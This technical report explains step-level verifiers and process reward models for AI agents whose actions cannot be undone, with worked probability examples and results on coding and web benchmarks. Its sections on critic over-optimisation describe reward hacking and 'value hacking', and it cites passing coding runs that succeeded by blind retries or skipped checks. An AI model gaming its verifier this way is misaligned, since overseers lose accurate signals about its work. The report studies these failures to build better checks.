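# Step-level verifiers for tool-using agents in environments that cannot be rewound

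## How step-level verifiers work and what they assume about the environment

A step-level verifier is a model or program that scores each action an AI agent takes. An agent is a language model with access to tools. It reads a task, clicks on a web page or runs a command, reads the result, and continues until it declares the task finished. If an action scores low, the system can ask the agent for a different one. Researchers first developed step-level verifiers for written mathematics, and since about 2025 they have been adapting them to agents that browse the web, write code and operate computers.

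Adapting step-level verifiers from written proofs to tool-using agents is difficult because rejecting an action does not undo it. Suppose a model is writing a proof and, in line 6, divides by a quantity that could be zero. The verifier flags line 6, a program deletes it, and the model writes a new one from the same five lines, losing only some computing time. Now suppose an agent has to order a black ink cartridge and orders the colour cartridge listed beside it. A verifier that reads the confirmation page will probably notice, but by then the shop has charged the card. Asking the agent for another action does not cancel the order, so the agent must continue with the wrong cartridge already on its way.

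### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for steps

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *policy* is the model that proposes the agent's actions. A *step* is one action together with the reasoning that produced it, and a *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole trajectory, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, while a *process reward* is a score for a single step. Models that predict these rewards are called outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs). A PRM is one kind of step-level verifier. A general-purpose language model prompted to check a step for errors can also serve as one, and so can a hand-written rule.

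Scoring steps takes more labeling than scoring outcomes, because every step needs a label. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also reports that outcome reward models transfer more easily between subjects, and that process reward models are easier to game, since a policy can collect reward by writing long, empty intermediate steps. But an outcome reward doesn't show where a solution went wrong, and it also rewards right answers reached through faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome feedback needed fewer labels to produce correct final answers, while process feedback was better for producing sound reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two on competition mathematics, and the verifiers trained on step-level labels performed better at every quantity of training data. Agents have another reason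 to use step-level scores that has little to do with training. If an agent is buying an ink cartridge, an outcome score arrives after the order has been placed, too late to prevent a wrong purchase.

At run time, the verifier scores each action before the system executes it. The policy proposes a candidate action based on the task and everything that has happened so far. If the verifier's score clears a threshold, the system executes the action. Otherwise, it discards the candidate and samples another from the policy, with or without giving the policy the reason for the rejection. This step, called *resampling*, repeats until a candidate passes or the attempts run out. A common variant draws several candidates at once and executes the one with the highest score.

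The verifier can let a wrong action through (a *false pass*) or reject a right one (a *false block*). A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, and it can mislead badly when most steps are correct. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025), a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model judged 1,152 solution steps, of which human labellers had marked 11.2% as wrong. The model's verdicts were right about 79% of the time, whereas a verifier that passed every step would have been right 89% of the time without catching any of the wrong steps.

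### Labels from repeated continuation

Human labels for steps are expensive, so most of the scale in mathematical PRMs comes from an automatic procedure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured that potential directly. They take a problem whose answer they know and a worked solution to it, and cut the solution off after some step. A second model, the "completer", then writes N separate continuations from that point to a final answer. The soft label for the step is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer:

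soft label = (continuations that end correctly) / N

A step's soft label is the fraction of its continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label roughly 440,000 solutions.

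Labeling every step of a seven-step solution takes 56 continuations, which is a lot of text to generate. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced this number with a binary search. The search starts by generating continuations from the middle of the solution. If none succeeds, the first mistake is very likely in the first half; otherwise, the search moves to the second half. It then keeps halving the part that remains.

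The labels are noisy. On 160 steps that the Math-Shepherd team checked by hand, hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because a completer with enough tries will sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that PRMs with continuation labels were the best at picking one of eight complete solutions. But they were the worst at locating wrong steps on ProcessBench, behind PRMs with labels from a language model and from people, despite having the most training data. A plausible reason is that continuation labels measure whether the right answer is still reachable, which is different from whether the step is right. That difference may not matter much in a proof. But suppose an agent orders the wrong cartridge, notices, and then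 orders the right one as well. If the final check only looks for a black cartridge in the order history, the first order gets a good label because the agent could still complete the task.

All of this requires the ability to return to an earlier state. To generate eight continuations from step 4, the program has to start from step 4 eight times, which is trivial in mathematics because the state is the text and a program can copy text. Methods that use a PRM during generation rely on the same property. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that small errors in a learned verifier can grow as generation proceeds, and proves, for a specific model of those errors, that occasionally erasing some of the generated text limits this growth. An agent cannot erase an action it has already taken in an environment that cannot be rewound.

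Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, notes that the result of a step in mathematical reasoning is known and fixed in advance, while an agent's actions have uncertain effects in an outside environment. His PRM keeps the same general idea of value, estimating Q(s, a), the expected future reward if the agent takes action a after history s and then follows its usual policy. To get labels without rewinding the environment, he runs whole tasks many times from the start, groups the runs that pass through the same history and action, and averages their final rewards. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, three rounds of this process raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1% on games outside its training set. Picking the best of 16 candidates at each turn added about three percentage points.

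The grouping depends on histories recurring. They do in a text game that restarts identically and accepts short commands, though Choudhury notes that even there relatively few states came up more than once. On a live shopping site, where prices, stock and advertisements change between visits, two runs would seldom share a history for long, so the "average" would usually be over a single run. *AgentRM* (2025) organises its runs into search trees instead, but it too works in ALFWorld and similar simulators. *CoMAP* (2026), which trains an agent together with a model that predicts the results of its actions, is unusually explicit that its comparison of alternative actions assumes the environment can be restored. Live websites or services with irreversible side effects would need training signals from forward-only logs, which the paper leaves to future work. However, CoMAP needs restoration only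 in training, and at run time it executes a single action per step. A verifier can therefore learn in a simulator and then work on a live site, although it is uncertain whether its scores still mean the same thing there.

### Environments without a way back

Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, gave the difficulty a name. To serialize a state is to write it out completely enough that a program can rebuild it later. A *non-serializable environment* is one whose state nobody can save and rebuild at an arbitrary moment, and in which each action changes the state in place, possibly for good. They draw four consequences:

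- There are no rollbacks. Once an action has changed the state, no procedure brings the old one back.
- There is no copying. One cannot make several instances of the current state to see what different actions would do in each.
- There is no branching. Methods that run several continuations from one state do not apply directly. Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind well-known game-playing programs, is their example.
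- Exploration is limited, because the agent can only move forward.

Without branching, neither the search methods nor the Math-Shepherd labelling procedure can be used. The example given of such an environment is a Docker container, a lightweight isolated computer, in which a coding agent works.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) defines the opposite property, also for coding agents. A sandbox is "forkable at horizon h" if one can save its state and restore it so that any fixed sequence of h actions has the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original. This definition allows random results, and it allows the two copies to differ in ways that don't affect the results of the next h actions. For example, a background process can die in the restored copy if nothing within the horizon depends on it.

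Non-serializable and irreversible are different properties, and either can occur without the other. If a container cannot be restored, an engineer can throw it away and start a new one without leaving anyone outside worse off. A bank can presumably back up its own database whenever it likes, but an agent that has sent a payment through that bank cannot call it back. Better tooling is the remedy for non-serializability, whereas dealing with irreversibility requires looking at the action itself.

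*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) splits an agent's state in two. The *epistemic* state is the agent's context, meaning what it has read, concluded and written down. A program can always cut this back to an earlier point. The *world* state is everything the agent has changed outside itself, and whether those changes can be undone depends on the actions that made them. Cutting back only the context can make matters worse, because an agent with no record of its first order may well place a second.

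They then sort actions into four classes by their effect on the world:

| Class | Effect on the world | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file, querying a database, fetching a web page | None |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file (delete it), setting a flag (unset it) | The inverse action, usually cheap |
| Compensable | No exact inverse, but a follow-up leaves an acceptable state | Sending an email (send a correction), booking a ticket (cancel for a fee) | Always more than zero |
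| Irreversible | No compensation, or only at prohibitive cost | A settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | No price buys it back |

In ordinary computing, "idempotent" also covers writes that have no further effect when repeated, such as setting a flag that is already set. Zhai and colleagues use it only for actions that change nothing at all, called read-only probes elsewhere in this report. Buying the ink cartridge is compensable if the shop takes returns. An action's class can also change over time. For example, creating a file is exactly reversible only until another program reads it.

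They mainly argue that the costs in the last column depend on the actions, not the algorithm. A settled payment, for example, is hard to undo whichever algorithm is used. They summarise a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If an agent has ten tools and only the one that sends email is neither, its ratio is 0.9 whether it sends one message or forty. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide to what a given run will cost.

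The experiments in *Revisable by Design* used simulated tools and studied users who change their minds partway through a task, rather than agents that make mistakes, but one result applies to both. Undoing work only as far back as the earliest conflicting action gave results of about the same quality as undoing everything and starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), and it discarded 0.78 completed actions per run instead of 11.41. It is therefore very useful to know which action went wrong, and a step-level verifier is meant to identify that action.

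### Where a second attempt can happen

Resampling can take place before any action runs. The policy proposes actions, and none runs until the verifier accepts one. Choudhury's best-of-16 works this way, as does the one-step lookahead that Zainullina and colleagues use. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), a training method for computer-use agents, the verifier scores candidates that never run in the live browser. This approach requires nothing from the environment, but the verifier must judge an action without seeing its effect, so it cannot detect some mistakes. For example, a button marked "Continue" may open a form or place the order.

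A verifier can also act after execution, if the system saves a snapshot of the state first. The agent takes the action, the verifier checks the actual result, and if the result is bad, the system restores the snapshot so the agent can try again. Checking an actual result is much easier than predicting one. But the environment must be forkable, and the snapshot must cover everything the action affected, so restoring a virtual machine is not enough if the agent has sent an email.

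Finally, the system can let the agent finish several attempts and keep the best one. This works even where no intermediate state can be saved, provided that each attempt gets a fresh copy of the starting point. Such copies are easy to make for a code repository but not for a customer's real account, where five attempts at ordering a cartridge may place five orders.

### What resampling is worth

In a hypothetical system, the policy proposes a wrong action on 10% of steps, and the verifier judges every candidate action before execution. The verifier passes 30% of wrong actions (its false-pass rate) and blocks 10% of correct ones (its false-block rate).

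Suppose a policy proposes the right action 90% of the time, and a verifier passes 90% of right actions and 30% of wrong ones. The probability that a proposal is right and passes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that it is wrong and passes is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. So 84% of proposals pass, and the other 16% go back to the policy. If the system resamples until a proposal passes, the action it executes is wrong with probability 0.03/0.84, or 3.6%. This mediocre verifier cuts the error rate by almost two thirds. Over a 20-step task in which mistakes can't be repaired, the probability that every step is right rises from 0.9^20, about 12%, to 0.964^20, about 48%.

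Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. Write a for the probability that a proposal is right and passes, and s for the probability that it passes at all. With up to N attempts, the chance of ending up with a right action is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor, the chance that anything passes, quickly approaches 1 as attempts increase. The first factor, a/s, sets an upper limit that more attempts cannot raise, here 0.81/0.84, or 96.4%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already warned, using code generation as its case, that the gap between perfect and imperfect verifiers could limit the gains from resampling.

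The same overall error rate of 10% could instead come from a policy that is always wrong on a tenth of the steps and always right on the rest. The hard steps might be those with a misleading button label. Every proposal on a hard step is wrong, so unlimited resampling always ends in a wrong action. If the hard steps fall at random, the chance of 20 right steps is back at 12%, the same as without a verifier. With a limit of three attempts, the verifier rejects all three wrong proposals with probability 0.7^3 = 0.34, so a wrong action still gets through on 66% of the hard steps.

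This is what happens across all steps as the limit goes up, in percent:

| Attempts allowed | Errors spread evenly: right / wrong / nothing passes | Errors on a tenth of steps: right / wrong / nothing passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 / 3.0 / 16.0 | 81.0 / 3.0 / 16.0 |
| 2 | 94.0 / 3.5 / 2.6 | 89.1 / 5.1 / 5.8 |
| 3 | 96.0 / 3.6 / 0.4 | 89.9 / 6.6 / 3.5 |
| No limit | 96.4 / 3.6 / 0 | 90.0 / 10.0 / 0 |

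The top row is identical in both columns, so testing this policy and verifier on one proposal per step would not reveal which situation applies. The difference only appears on the second attempt. When errors cluster, the extra attempts mostly recover right actions that the verifier wrongly blocked, while each one gives a wrong action another chance to pass. The cases where nothing passes are then valuable, since the system can stop there or ask a person.

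The two results differ in whether they assume that every attempt at every step has the same 10% chance of being wrong, regardless of earlier attempts. Under that assumption, a rejected candidate is no evidence about the next one, but if errors cluster, a wrong proposal suggests that the next will be wrong too. Iyengar's formula holds in both cases because it assumes independence only within a given task and lets difficulty vary between tasks, but it is a mistake to use an average error rate in it.

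Measurements so far mostly suggest that failures cluster on particular problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% on a set of competition mathematics problems. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models does not obviously help, since Gemma-7B, from another developer, tends to fail on the same ones.

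Some designs assume that errors are independent across model calls. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which has several calls vote on each small action, justifies this assumption by the calls' different random seeds and sampling temperatures, though it also analyses a relaxed version. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested repeated sampling on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two draws from the same model correlated at about 0.91, which makes 30 draws equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The exact figure should not be expected to transfer to a task as different as clicking buttons, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new random seed makes errors independent.

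Another problem for agents is that their failed actions stay in the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small-model agents just after one of their tool calls had failed. On a large fraction of the test items, the failed call became the single most likely next action, which it had never been before the failure. Those calls had already run, so the result does not apply directly to a verifier that rejects candidate actions before they run and can leave them out of the context. It does suggest caution about including a rejected action and criticism of it in the next prompt.

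The 20-step calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which looks doubtful too. Zainullina and colleagues, who make a similar calculation with 80% per step, note that the result depends on how well the agent corrects itself. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), file edits by a GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In a separate set of tool-use runs, after a call left the expected path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. A false pass early in a task therefore probably does more damage than the calculation above implies.

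The verifier's verdicts need not be independent either. The example gave it a new 30% chance of being fooled on each attempt. But if the verifier is deterministic and the policy keeps proposing the same wrong action, the verdict won't change, so the action passes at once on 30% of the hard steps and never passes on the other 70%, however long the loop runs. Asking other judges may not help. In one of Iyengar's mathematics datasets, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to pick the same wrong answer, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. A verifier that shares a base model with the policy may therefore be worst at catching the policy's own mistakes, and a false-pass rate measured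 on another model's errors could be much too low.

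## Coding agents in containers that could not be restored

Zainullina and colleagues wanted to search over a coding agent's actions without going back a step. Their agent ran in SWE-agent, an open framework in which a language model fixes software bugs by typing commands into a Docker container. The agent reads the bug report, looks through the repository, edits files, runs tests and types "submit" when it has finished. It often fixed a bug on one attempt and failed on the next. With GPT-4o as the policy, it fixed 22% of the bugs in a single attempt and 46% in at least one of five attempts. A verifier that recognises good actions could in principle recover some of that difference.

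### Why saving and replaying did not work

Docker can save a running container with a tool called CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace), but Zainullina and colleagues judged it too unreliable for search. Programs in a container exchange data through shared memory and similar channels, which CRIU cannot guarantee to preserve consistently. Coding agents also start background processes, such as a test server that starts several workers. The operating system gives each process an ID number, which other processes use to find and control it. After a restore, these numbers can change and the link between a parent process and its children can break, so a test server that worked before the snapshot may stop responding.

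The alternative is to start a fresh container and replay the earlier commands. This is slow because the commands may include compiling the project or running its test suite. Trying three alternatives to the chosen action at every step of a 30-step run would mean replaying 1,305 commands. The replayed container may also end up in a different state, since some commands depend on the clock, random numbers, external systems or the order in which processes run. The verifier would then score an action in a state the agent was never in.

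These problems affect some bugs more than others. An earlier system, SWE-Search, ran a tree search by saving only the changes to the repository's files, and achieved meaningful gains. Zainullina and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect problems with race conditions (bugs that depend on timing) and external services that keep their own state. Their conclusion is also specific to the tools of early 2025, and newer sandboxes can restore much more of a running container.

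### One-step lookahead

Their first method, *one-step lookahead*, repeats three operations until the agent finishes:

1. Sample K candidate actions from the policy, all from the same history.
2. Have a critic estimate the action-value Q(s, a) of each candidate, here roughly the probability that the agent will end up fixing the bug.
3. Execute the candidate with the highest estimate and add its output to the history.

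Suppose the agent has to fix a bug reported in a date parser. The policy might propose opening the parser's source file, running the existing tests, editing the parser immediately, or writing a short script that reproduces the bug. If the critic gives the script the highest estimate, the system runs the script and discards the other three proposals. Those three never ran, so there is nothing to undo, and they don't stay in the agent's context. The method looks only one action ahead, so the critic's estimate has to account for everything that happens later.

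The extra cost is moderate because the K candidates share one history, and long histories make input the main expense of running an agent. Only the output grows by a factor of K. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, but it has to wait for the longest one. One weakness is that the method has no threshold, so the system executes the least bad candidate even if all four are bad. A resampling loop with a threshold could stop and ask a person.

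### Trajectory selection

In the second method, *trajectory selection*, the agent makes N complete attempts at the same bug. The critic scores the final action of each attempt, in effect predicting whether the attempt succeeded, and the system keeps the code change from the highest-scoring attempt.

The method needs N separate copies of the starting state. If the second attempt began in the first one's container, it would start with half-edited files and leftover processes, and its code change would include the first attempt's mistakes. The attempts have no effect outside their containers, so discarding all but one is harmless.

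Choosing among finished attempts has since become its own research topic. *SWE-RM*, for example, develops reward models that score a coding run without executing tests, partly because good tests are hard to collect and cannot distinguish two runs that both pass.

### Training a critic on complete runs

Both methods depend on the critic. Zainullina and colleagues trained it on about 80,000 complete trajectories, each with only an outcome reward, instead of labelling steps by repeated continuation as Math-Shepherd does. The trajectories came from 6,500 bug fixes and similar changes in 2,500 Python repositories. The researchers collected them in rounds, fine-tuning the policy on its successes after each round. The value of an action depends on which policy continues from there, so the critic's prompt names the policy. The critic is Llama 3.1 70B with an output layer that produces one number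 at the end of each agent turn.

The simplest training target for an action is the final reward of its run, which is called a Monte Carlo target. Such targets are noisy. If an agent writes a good reproduction script, finds the right file and then breaks it with a careless edit, the script gets a target of 0. *Temporal-difference learning* reduces the noise by using the critic's own estimate for the next action as part of the target. In its standard form, with no reward until the end, the target is

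target(t) = γ × [(1 − λ) × Q(t+1) + λ × target(t+1)]

where Q(t+1) is the critic's current estimate for the next action in the same run, and the last action's target is the final reward. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. The parameter λ sets the mixture, with λ = 1 giving the Monte Carlo target and λ = 0 relying entirely on the next estimate.

In the failed run above, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.7, the careless edit comes last and has a target of 0. Suppose the critic currently scores that edit at 0.1 and finding the right file at 0.6, the latter because similar actions in other runs often led to a fix. The target for finding the file is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03, and the target for the script is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 0.20. The script gets some credit although the run failed. The calculation uses only the log of a single run and the critic's scores, so it doesn't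 require returning to an earlier state. Unlike Choudhury's averages, it also doesn't need two runs to share an identical history, because a neural network can generalise between similar ones.

The drawback is bias, because errors in the critic's estimates enter its own training targets. In these experiments, λ = 0.7 gave a higher success rate than either extreme. The success rate also rose as γ approached 1. With less discounting, runs became longer, and the agent was less likely to skip steps such as testing or reproducing the bug.

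The final reward can be high even when the agent worked badly, and no choice of λ fixes this. *AgentLens* examined 1,815 runs by coding agents and classed 10.7% of the passing ones as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, skipped verification or repeatedly broke working code. A critic trained on test results gives these runs full marks. During training, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) supplements the test result with a PRM that scores intermediate steps against written criteria.

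### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects on GitHub, each with hidden tests for the solution. Zainullina and colleagues ran most experiments on 50 randomly chosen problems. For a policy fine-tuned from the open model Qwen2.5-72B, they ran each experiment with ten random seeds. They restarted any run that ended without a submission, for example because the model had run out of context, up to ten times. These restarts alone raised the Qwen-based policy's success rate from 16.2% to 22.8%.

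| Method (restarts allowed, 50 problems) | Qwen-based policy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead with 4 candidates | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Best of 10 attempts | 37.6% | not run |
| Lookahead and best of 5 attempts | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Lookahead and best of 10 attempts | 44.1% | not run |

For the Qwen-based policy, choosing among four candidates at each step improved results about as much as choosing among five complete attempts. The GPT-4o column is also encouraging because the critic was not trained on any GPT-4o trajectories. But a perfect selector would have reached 41.8% from five attempts by the Qwen-based policy without lookahead, so the critic achieved only about half of the possible improvement.

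On the full benchmark, a larger setup with eight candidates and 15 attempts solved 40.8%, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. Despite the additional computing, this was lower than the 44.1% on 50 problems. The choice of those 50 problems could easily have shifted the score by several percentage points, which averaging over ten seeds does not correct for. The team also seems to have chosen some settings using the same 50 problems. The improvements over the policy alone are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

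The absolute scores are now out of date. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an archived leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 1, 2026, with a simple command-line-only framework. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. OpenAI had stopped reporting it in February and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. All the frontier models it checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. These flaws and the memorization should affect the comparison in the table above less, because each column uses one policy throughout.

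### What happens when the search pushes harder on the critic

More candidates give the policy more chances to propose a good action, but they also give the critic more chances to overrate a bad one. Suppose 50% of a policy's proposals are right, 45% are wrong and get low scores, and 5% are wrong in a way that makes the critic score them above everything else. Lookahead picks a right action if at least one candidate is right and none is overrated, which has probability 0.95^K − 0.45^K:

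| Candidates (K) | Chance of executing a right action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 16 | 44% |

With 16 candidates, this agent does worse than it would by executing its first proposal without a critic. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the general phenomenon, *reward hacking*, as optimization against an imperfect substitute for the real goal, which leads to high-scoring but low-quality results. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) distinguishes cases where choosing the best of N answers keeps improving results as N grows from cases where it turns into reward hacking.

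In the coding experiments, success rose with K and levelled off at about eight candidates, a milder result than the collapse in the table. Zainullina and colleagues attribute the plateau to their critic's limited ability to distinguish between plausible actions. A stronger critic would presumably raise that limit. In single runs without restarts, lookahead reached 26.8% with a 70B Llama critic and 21.0% with an 8B one. It reached 22.8% with a critic based on Qwen2.5-72B, the same model as the policy. This fits the worry that a verifier shares blind spots with a policy built on the same model, but the evidence is weak because the team tuned the training settings only for the 70B Llama critic.

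They also saw a more direct sign of over-optimization, which they call *value hacking*. The critic's average estimates for failing trajectories rose when lookahead was on. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates would produce this effect even if the candidates were equally good. If four actions all have a true value of 0.50 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest estimate will average about 0.60, and with eight actions about 0.64. Some of the rise may be real, since a run can take better actions and still fail. But a threshold set on ordinary runs would probably be too lenient once the same critic also chooses the actions, and the false-pass rate measured beforehand would be too low.

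They propose retraining the critic over several rounds on trajectories the search produces, especially those where the search was misled. This again requires only complete runs. Another option is to follow the scores less strictly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robots whose verifier picks among candidate movements, also found that the verifier increasingly picks overrated candidates as N grows. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, helped modestly. No single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success under every type of verifier error.

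### Comments during the run

Other systems let the action run and then report what went wrong, so that the agent can repair the error in later steps. This *forward repair* works well for code because an agent can usually fix a bad edit with another edit.

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to comment on the work of larger coding agents every five or ten steps. The critic checks the trajectory for 12 types of error, such as repeating a failed step, and gives a sentence or two of general guidance for each error it finds. The use of a fixed list of error types follows an earlier system from *When Agents Go Astray* (2025). In one run, the agent used a command that inserts text wherever a pattern matches, and silently duplicated a method in the file. The critic pointed out the repetition and the unsuitable tool, the agent rewrote the code a different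 way, and the final version passed the tests.

The best trained critic for each of six agents raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of two comment intervals in each case. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, rising from 21.6% to 37.6%, but without a critic it submitted a solution in only 36% of runs. The system also reminds agents to submit when they are running out of steps, and even an untrained critic raised this agent's success to 29.8%, so much of the gain may have come from submitting more often. GPT-OSS-120B gives clearer evidence that training the critic helps, because this agent already submitted a solution in 95% of runs. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered its success from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained version raised it to 34.8%.

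When a critic suggests specific code, it can be hard to tell whether the agent is repairing its own work. Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the problems when Claude Opus 4.6 served as the critic and could suggest specific code, compared with 26.8% when the comments were general. But in 23 of 50 runs examined, the critic was doing a good part of the task, since more than 30% of the lines in the final code change came directly from it.

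Meta uses forward repair in production. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that reads a coding agent's trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working, and inserts advice when it detects a loop, a departure from the user's instructions or repeated tool errors. The agent recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. "Recovered" means that a language-model judge detected progress and no repeat of the problem in the next 15 steps, which is much weaker than completing the task. These percentages also have no comparison group, and the team reports that agents sometimes recovered before delayed advice arrived. A randomized comparison on live traffic provides better evidence and found smaller effects. Over 15 days, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often.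 The agent ignored the advice in 37% of the failed recoveries that the team examined, which was the most common reason for failure. LivePlan, which *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) covers alongside Wink, triggers its advice with predefined rules instead of a model.

Some errors leave no trace in the trajectory. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to classify voice clips. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown", and no command reported an error. The paper's verifier can read the agent's files and run its own code on them, but cannot change them. It found that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, traced this to the path and told the agent, which fixed it. On 54 difficult data science competitions, this kind of feedback raised the agent's average leaderboard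 percentile from 25.5 to 36.1, counting the best of five attempts. When the verifier could read files but not run code, the percentile was 31.8, although that difference was not statistically significant. DataPRM, a smaller model that also runs code but scores each step separately, lowered the percentile to 23.1.

More frequent reviews are not necessarily better. On an easier set of competitions with one attempt each, the average percentile was 48.4 without a verifier, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10 turns and 52.7 with one every 5. Naik and colleagues attribute the drop at the shortest interval to interruptions.

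### When correct warnings still do harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of interrupting agents during question answering, web research and simulated household tasks. Their critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of ranking a random failing case as riskier than a random successful one. They tested two versions of the system. When the critic predicted failure, one version undid the last action and let the agent retry, while the other left the action in place and added a warning. On question answering, both cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to below 39%, so being able to restore the state did not prevent the damage. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, often on answers that were already correct.

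They write the change in success rate as

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. In a pilot on the household tasks, where one agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The formula gives a gain of between four and five points, close to the 4.7 they measured. With the same r and d, an agent that fails half the time would lose 22 points.

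One-step lookahead avoids some of this damage because the policy never sees its rejected proposals. Trajectory selection does not intervene in a run before it ends. On question answering, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening with perfect failure prediction would add 4.0 to 7.7 points, while choosing perfectly between two finished attempts would add 6.7 to 11.0. They did not test coding agents, and r and d varied so much between agents that these numbers probably don't apply to them. But by the formula, when an agent already solves 97% of its tasks, even a critic whose comments rescue every failure does net harm if they also turn more than about 3% of the successes into failures.

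## Process reward models for web agents: Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter and PRO-CUA

Trajectory selection suits coding agents in separate containers, but not agents on live websites, where each attempt may cost money. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable plane ticket. They argue that a web verifier has to judge each action before the browser executes it. Their process reward model, Web-Shepherd, scores how far a candidate action advances the user's goal. They describe it as the first reward model trained specifically to evaluate web navigation.

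### Scoring an action against a checklist

Web-Shepherd is a small language model, with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters. It reads a web page mainly as an *accessibility tree*, a text list of the page's buttons, links and fields, each with an ID. Before the agent starts, Web-Shepherd turns the instruction into a checklist of deliberately coarse subgoals. For example, applying two filters counts as one subgoal, so the agent can apply them in either order.

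At each step, the verifier reads the checklist, the current page, the earlier actions and the candidate action with its reasoning. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then labels every checklist item "Yes" (done), "In Progress" or "No". The program doesn't just take the label that the model writes. It reads the probability that the model assigns to each label, and computes

score = (1/L) × Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

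where L is the number of checklist items and the sum runs over all of them. Web-Shepherd repeats the evaluation five times and averages the scores.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order one black ink cartridge and have it delivered to the office. The agent is looking at search results, and the policy proposes either clicking "Add to basket" beside a black cartridge or scrolling down. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

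| Checklist item | "Add to basket": Yes / In Progress | Value | Scroll: Yes / In Progress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right cartridge | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Add one to the basket | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Set the office as the delivery address | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Place the order | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.46 | | 0.13 |

Items the agent has already completed keep counting at later steps, so the score should rise as the task proceeds. In a sample of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, the score rose steadily in the successful runs and stayed fairly flat in the failed ones.

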